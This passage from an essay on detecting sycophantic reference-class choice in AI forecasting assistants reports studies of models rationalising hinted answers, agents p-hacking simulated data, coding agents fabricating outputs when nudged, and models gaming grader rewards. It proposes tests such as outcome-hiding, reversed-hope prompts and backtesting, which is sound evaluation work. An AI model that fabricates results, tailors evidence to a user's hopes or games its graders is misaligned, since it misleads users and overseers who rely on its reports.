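Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions. They called a pair unfaithful if the model was much more accurate on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Models switched arguments between the two questions, and sometimes changed the facts, such as a film's release date. Some of these cases may instead occur because different wording leads the model to recall different facts.

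These models are old, and the best of them almost never failed. But comparing two latitudes leaves much less room for choice than deciding which past mergers are similar to a new one, so the low failure rates here are only weak evidence that models choose reference classes sensibly.

A developer can also examine the model's internal activity. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and studied cases where models adopted the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. They trained small programs called probes to recognize these cases from the model's internal activity. Probes that ran before the model wrote any reasoning predicted these cases as well as another language model that read all of the reasoning. Probes that ran after the reasoning did better than that other model. Nobody seems to have trained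 a probe to recognize convenient reference classes, and users of a commercial assistant can't see its internal activity.

### Fix the rule before seeing the rate

A developer can hide the outcomes until the model has settled on a reference class, which makes it harder for the model to choose a class because of its base rate. The model writes an inclusion rule, such as "supermarket mergers since 2000 in which at least a fifth of the stores overlapped". A program then lists the mergers in the records that match the rule, without their outcomes. The model can still flag a merger as not belonging, but only before the program reveals how many the regulator blocked.

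Telling the model to be careful isn't a substitute, as an experiment with statistical tests shows. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave AI agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis chosen in advance would look statistically significant about 5% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. Some agents tried to correct for having run several tests, but this didn't solve the problem, because the results had already influenced which tests they ran.

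Gunsilius and colleagues detect such selection by rerunning the agent on random parts of the data. They compare how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favorable with how often it picks it overall:

Selection multiplier = chance of picking the analysis when its result is favorable / chance of picking it overall

A multiplier of 1 means that favorable results made no difference. In one application, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its own search but still had a multiplier of 2.42. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the agent's p-value (the chance of a result at least as strong as the one found if there is no effect) by this number corrects for the selection. A reported p-value of 0.03 would become about 0.07 and no longer count as significant.

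A developer could adapt this idea to reference classes by shuffling the outcomes in a table of past mergers, which changes each class's rate but not its relevance to the user's merger. Suppose the user hopes the merger will be blocked, and the model picks the overlapping-stores class in 60% of the runs where its shuffled rate of blocked mergers is high, but in 20% of the runs where it is low. The rate is then influencing the choice in the direction the user wants. The direction matters because a model may have a good reason to look at outcomes, such as learning which features affect them, but that would draw it to classes with unusually low rates as well as high ones.

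Hiding the outcomes doesn't work if the model has already learned, for example, which supermarket mergers the regulator blocked, because it may write a rule that includes those mergers. A rule written without knowledge of the outcomes can also be a poor one. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) point out in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that registering a study's analysis in advance similarly limits selective reporting but doesn't guarantee that the analysis is representative of the reasonable ones.

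### Check that the cases exist

The simplest check is to look up the cases the assistant says it counted. For each one, a checker should confirm that it happened, that it fits the rule and that the assistant recorded its outcome correctly. If the assistant invented a tenth of the cases in a large class, a random sample of 10 has a 65% chance of including at least one invented case, and a sample of 25 has a 93% chance.

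*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a case where this check would have been useful. Claude Code and Codex had correctly concluded that they couldn't complete a published analysis. When the prompt nudged them to confirm the published results, both abandoned that conclusion and made up plausible outputs, filling the gaps with numbers from the paper. The nudge barely changed Claude Code's overall accuracy and raised Codex's from 62% to 74%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the fabrication.

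Missing cases are harder to find than invented ones. If the payroll user's assistant left out some of the failures, every company on its list would still be real. To find the omissions, the checker needs to apply the inclusion rule independently and compare the two lists. The comparison won't reveal cases that both searches missed because they relied on the same incomplete sources.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) traced forecasting errors through agents' research records and found that one recurring mistake was applying correct evidence to the wrong case. A checker who confirms only that the evidence is accurate, for example that a merger took place, would miss this.

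### Reverse the user's hope

A more direct test is to ask the same question twice, changing only what the user hopes for. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) argues that calling a model sycophantic is a causal claim, because it means the model would have answered differently if the same person had taken the opposite view. Comparing the two answers tests that claim, even if nobody knows the correct answer.

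For the supermarket merger, suppose experts who don't know about the test agree on 12 defensible reference classes. These include all mergers the regulator has reviewed, food retail mergers, mergers of this size and mergers with many overlapping stores. The share that the regulator blocked in each class is:

4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 14%, 16%, 19%, 23%, 28%, 34%, 38%

The median is 15%. The developer puts the question to the model in three separate conversations:

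| User's stated hope | Base rate the model cites | Rank, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator approves the merger | 6% | 2nd |
| None | 16% | 7th |
| The regulator blocks the merger | 34% | 11th |

This is suspicious, but it could be chance. If the model picked classes at random and ignored the user's hope, the rank for "blocks" would be at least nine places above the rank for "approves" about 4% of the time. In 100 questions, a developer would expect about four such results from an unbiased model.

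The developer should therefore average over many questions, each with its own list of classes. If the user's hopes don't affect the model's choice, the average rank should be the same whichever outcome the user wants. Under random choice from 12 classes, the difference between two ranks has a standard deviation of about 4.9 places, so the average difference over 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.5. An average rank of 7.5 when users hope for yes and 5.5 when they hope for no would be a difference of four standard errors. The developer can run this test before the outcomes are known. It is more sensitive if the model usually picks the same class when the prompt is unchanged.

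The result could still mislead if the two versions contain different evidence. A user who writes "I'm sure they'll block it" may know something about the regulator, while "I hope they block it" is almost no evidence of what the regulator will do. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models often moved toward a claim in the prompt whether or not it was the user's own belief. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, they more often sided with the source. Some apparent sycophancy may therefore be an ordinary response to information. The prompt could include a neutral reason for the hope, such as a small bet with a friend, so that the model has less reason to treat the hope as evidence.

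Models may also change their answers just because someone asks again. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pressure from a user with a neutral request to reconsider and found different effects. If the user expresses a hope partway through the conversation, as real users often do, the developer should include a similar neutral request as a control.

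A model can pass this test with a poorly chosen reference class. If it always cited the 4% rate for all mergers, its answers wouldn't depend on the user's hope, but they would ignore everything that makes this merger unusual.

### Specification curves

The ordered list of 12 rates is a small version of a specification curve. To make one, a researcher runs every reasonable analysis of the same data and sorts the results to see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis. Miao and colleagues built a curve of 4,392 analyses for the immigration question from their agents' logged attempts, for about $100. The range of results was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

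They also propose a number for how unusual a reported result is, called the m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as high, share with a result at least as low)

If people picked reasonable analyses at random, m-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among the human researchers' analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, nearly three times the 5% that random choice would produce. That suggests selective reporting, although the figure depends on which analyses the agents generated.

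For the supermarket merger, 2 of the 12 classes have rates of 34% or more, so citing 34% has an m-value of 2 × 2/12, or 0.33. Citing 6% has the same m-value. Neither choice would look unusual to someone who saw only one of the conversations, which is why it is useful to compare conversations with opposite hopes. With 12 classes, the most extreme choice has an m-value of 2 × 1/12, or about 0.17, and no choice can have a lower one.

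Del Giudice and Gangestad note that a curve misleads if it includes analyses that nobody should have considered. If a researcher treats five two-way choices as arbitrary when one option in each was better, only 1 of the 32 combinations is fully justified, and the median of all 32 may mean very little. Similarly, adding 12 irrelevant classes with rates below 4% would pull the median for the merger below 4%, and a sensibly chosen rate of 16% would be the 19th lowest of 24.

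The reversed-hope test is less sensitive to this problem because the developer compares both answers with the same list. A poor list can make the test less likely to detect a bias, but it won't create a difference between the results for the two hopes.

### Reverse the question

The developer can also change the question instead of the user's hope, and ask for the chance that the regulator will approve the merger. The model should use the same past mergers for both questions, and the two probabilities should add up to 100%, assuming the companies don't withdraw. If it uses mergers of overlapping chains for one question and all mergers for the other, the wording has affected its choice of reference class. This could happen even when the user has no preference, as with the models that overestimated whichever outcome a question named.

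Other logical checks compare the model's answers to related questions. The chance of a block by June can't exceed the chance of a block by December, and the chances of a block, a conditional approval and an unconditional approval should add up to 100% if those are the only possibilities.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fixing such inconsistencies also makes forecasts more accurate. A language model wrote related versions of each ForecastBench question, and a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to search answered each one separately. The researchers then trained a small model to read the whole set, including the forecaster's reasoning, and revise the probabilities. This reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138.

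Without the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Disagreements between related forecasts can therefore point to useful differences in the evidence behind them.

But consistent forecasts are only weak evidence that a reference class is sensible. When Yuan and colleagues had an untrained model reconcile the forecasts, it removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. For the merger, a 34% chance of a block and a 66% chance of approval are consistent even if the 34% comes from a class chosen for convenience.

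### Change the base rate in the reasoning

A model may cite a sensible base rate that had no influence on its forecast. To check for this, a developer can edit the rate in the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. Suppose the model starts from 34% and raises its forecast to 40% because the regulator has opened a detailed inquiry. That multiplies the odds by about 1.3. If the developer changes the 34% to 15%, the same adjustment should give about 19%. If the forecast is still 40%, the cited rate probably didn't influence it.

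An unchanged forecast isn't proof of dishonest reasoning, because the model may remember the real rate and ignore the edited one, or it may have evidence strong enough to outweigh either. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning when their initial beliefs were strong, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common when those beliefs were weak. The developer should use edits that the model can't easily recognize as false and questions on which it has little other information.

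If the forecast does move, the model used the number. But it may have chosen that number to please the user, so the test that reverses the user's hope is still needed.

A related method is to remove sentences instead of editing them. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) identifies the sentences whose removal moves a model back toward the correct answer after a user has suggested a wrong one. A forecast has no known correct answer when it is made, but a developer could remove the sentence that introduces the reference class and see whether the model returns to the forecast it gives when the user doesn't say which outcome they hope for.

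### Backtest the way the model chooses

The developer has to test the model's choices on questions with known outcomes to see whether they predict well, because none of the tests so far can show this. For each question, the model picks a reference class using only what people knew at the time, and a program calculates the base rate. The program also calculates the base rates of the other defensible classes on the list, then compares the Brier scores over many questions.

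The developer should score the base rates before the model adjusts them, because a good adjustment can hide a bad class. If the model's chosen classes score 0.17 and classes picked at random from the same lists of candidates score a worse 0.19, the model's choices are improving the base rates. If both score 0.19, its explanations of why one class is better than another have no demonstrated value, even if they sound sensible.

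Information from after the forecast date can again make a backtest unreliable. Wang and colleagues set 287 questions on July 1, 2026, and let agents search a news archive and the live web as if it were still that day. A reviewing model, which didn't know the questions, withheld 16% of about 300,000 web pages because they contained later information or it couldn't tell when their contents had appeared. A backtest of reference classes has to screen the list of past cases in the same way, so the class for a forecast made in July can't include a merger that the regulator decided in August.

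Backtesting can also favor a rule for choosing classes by chance when a developer compares many rules. Suppose a developer tries 20, such as "use the narrowest class with at least 30 cases". If all the rules are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 0.01, the best one will appear to beat the average by nearly 0.02. The developer should pick a rule on one set of questions and report its score on another.

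Outsiders can make some of these checks with published forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives three AI forecasting systems' predictions and written reasoning, along with human forecasts of many of the same events. Anyone can check the cases the systems cite and, as events resolve, the base rates they started from. Asking a question again with the opposite outcome hoped for requires access to the systems.

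### Grade the written reasoning

Checking cases and rerunning models takes time, so developers may prefer to have a language model grade the reasoning. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade 55,463 rationales from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. It scored each one from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, including confirmation bias, causal reasoning and extreme confidence. The researchers combined these scores into one and compared it with accuracy.

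The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, measured relative to other recent forecasts on the same question, compared with 0.06 for older methods of analyzing text. Its correlation with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season was 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the older methods. The correlations are higher for forecasters because averaging over many questions removes much of the luck.

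The score was more useful for identifying weak forecasts than excellent ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine groups by score. Accuracy improved by 0.09 Brier points from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.02 from the seventh to the highest. A low score is therefore a fair reason to look more closely at an answer, but a high score is only weak evidence that an answer is better than other decent ones.

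The pattern most relevant to reference classes is "statistical reasoning", which appeared in 19% of the rationales. GPT-4o checked for the use of past data, which "could include forming a comparison class and deriving a base rate". This check records whether a forecaster used a class but doesn't assess whether the class was apt. The assistant could therefore get full marks for the merger with the 34% class, the 6% class or a class it had made up.

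People aren't obviously better graders than GPT-4o. In a sample of 5,190 rationales, ratings by other forecasters had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the combined score. The human ratings correlated much more strongly with length (0.62 with the square root of the word count), although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4o because it saw each forecaster's probability as well as the rationale, while the human raters saw only the rationale. In a later study with different questions, human ratings did slightly better on individual forecasts, with a correlation of 0.19 against 0.16.

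One can also compare the model's reasoning with what later happened. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents separately on outcome, evidence and reasoning across 345 resolved questions. The evidence score is the share of an agent's sources that also appear in a collection assembled after the outcome was known. The reasoning score is the share of the five most important events leading to the outcome that the agent had included in a diagram of causes.

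These are average results for agents that drew such diagrams, under three limits on what they could search:

| Information available | Correct answers | Key events found |
|---|---|---|
| News up to the middle of the forecast period | 64.4% | 9.8% |
| News up to the day before the outcome | 74.7% | 14.4% |
| The live web, with no date limit | 88.8% | 10.5% |

Agents with live web access answered correctly most often, probably because many could find the outcome, but they identified fewer of the key events than agents that stopped a day earlier. Ranking the agents only by correct answers would have put those with live access first for the wrong reason.

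The reasoning score has its own bias against base rates. It rewards an agent for naming events that turned out to matter to this merger, such as a minister's objection, so a careful count of 60 earlier mergers might earn no credit. It also relies on hindsight. If the regulator blocks the merger because of an unlikely last-minute complaint, an agent that did not predict the complaint may still have made the best possible forecast.

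### When a grade becomes a reward

Graders become less reliable when developers train models on their scores. The volunteers in Karvetski and colleagues' study wrote their rationales years before anyone devised the 60 patterns, so they couldn't have tailored their rationales to the patterns. A model in training could learn that writing "historically, about a third of such deals fail" raises its score, whether or not it has counted any deals. If it then put such a sentence in every answer, these sentences would no longer distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

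Training the model on human graders' ratings would probably teach it to write at length, because those ratings closely followed word count. Penalizing visible signs that the model picked a convenient reference class could teach it to omit those signs while still picking convenient classes.

Rewards based on behavior are harder to earn just by changing the wording, but a model can still exploit them. If it is penalized whenever its base rate changes with the user's hope, it can avoid the penalty by citing the broadest class every time. A model rewarded only for consistency can answer 50% to every question and its opposite. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by training on accuracy and consistency together and penalizing large departures from the original forecasts. A developer could similarly combine the reversed-hope test with a score for how well the chosen class predicts cases the model hasn't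 seen.

It would also be wise to keep at least one test out of training. If a model has learned to give the same answer to people who hope for opposite results, shuffling the outcomes in its records might still reveal that it picks reference classes for the base rates they produce.

### Which tests establish the most?

This ranking is a judgment based on what each test can rule out, since no study has compared them on reference classes. The strongest evidence comes first:

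| Test | What a good result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest the model's choices | Its classes predict better than the alternatives | Choices that change when a user expresses a hope |
| Reverse the user's hope | The hope doesn't affect the class | A class that is equally bad for everyone |
| Hide or shuffle the outcomes | The model didn't pick the class for its rate | Outcomes the model remembers; a poor rule |
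| Look up the cases | The count is real | Missing cases; a badly chosen class |
| Change the base rate in the reasoning | The forecast depends on the rate | Why the model chose that class |
| Reverse the question, or check related ones | The answers fit together | Consistent answers from a bad class |
| Grade the written reasoning | The answer has no obvious weakness | A convenient class with a good explanation |

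Backtesting comes first because it is the only one of these tests that measures whether the classes are useful for prediction. It is also the hardest to carry out for subjects such as payroll projects, where few people publish outcomes. A developer with good records should combine it with the reversed-hope test by giving the model resolved questions from users who hope for opposite outcomes.

The payroll user can't run hundreds of questions, but she can ask the assistant for its inclusion rule, the names of the 25 companies and the rates in any other classes it considered. She can also describe the same project in a new conversation, posing as someone who would be glad to see it canceled. If the assistant now compares her company with a different group, she should ask it why.
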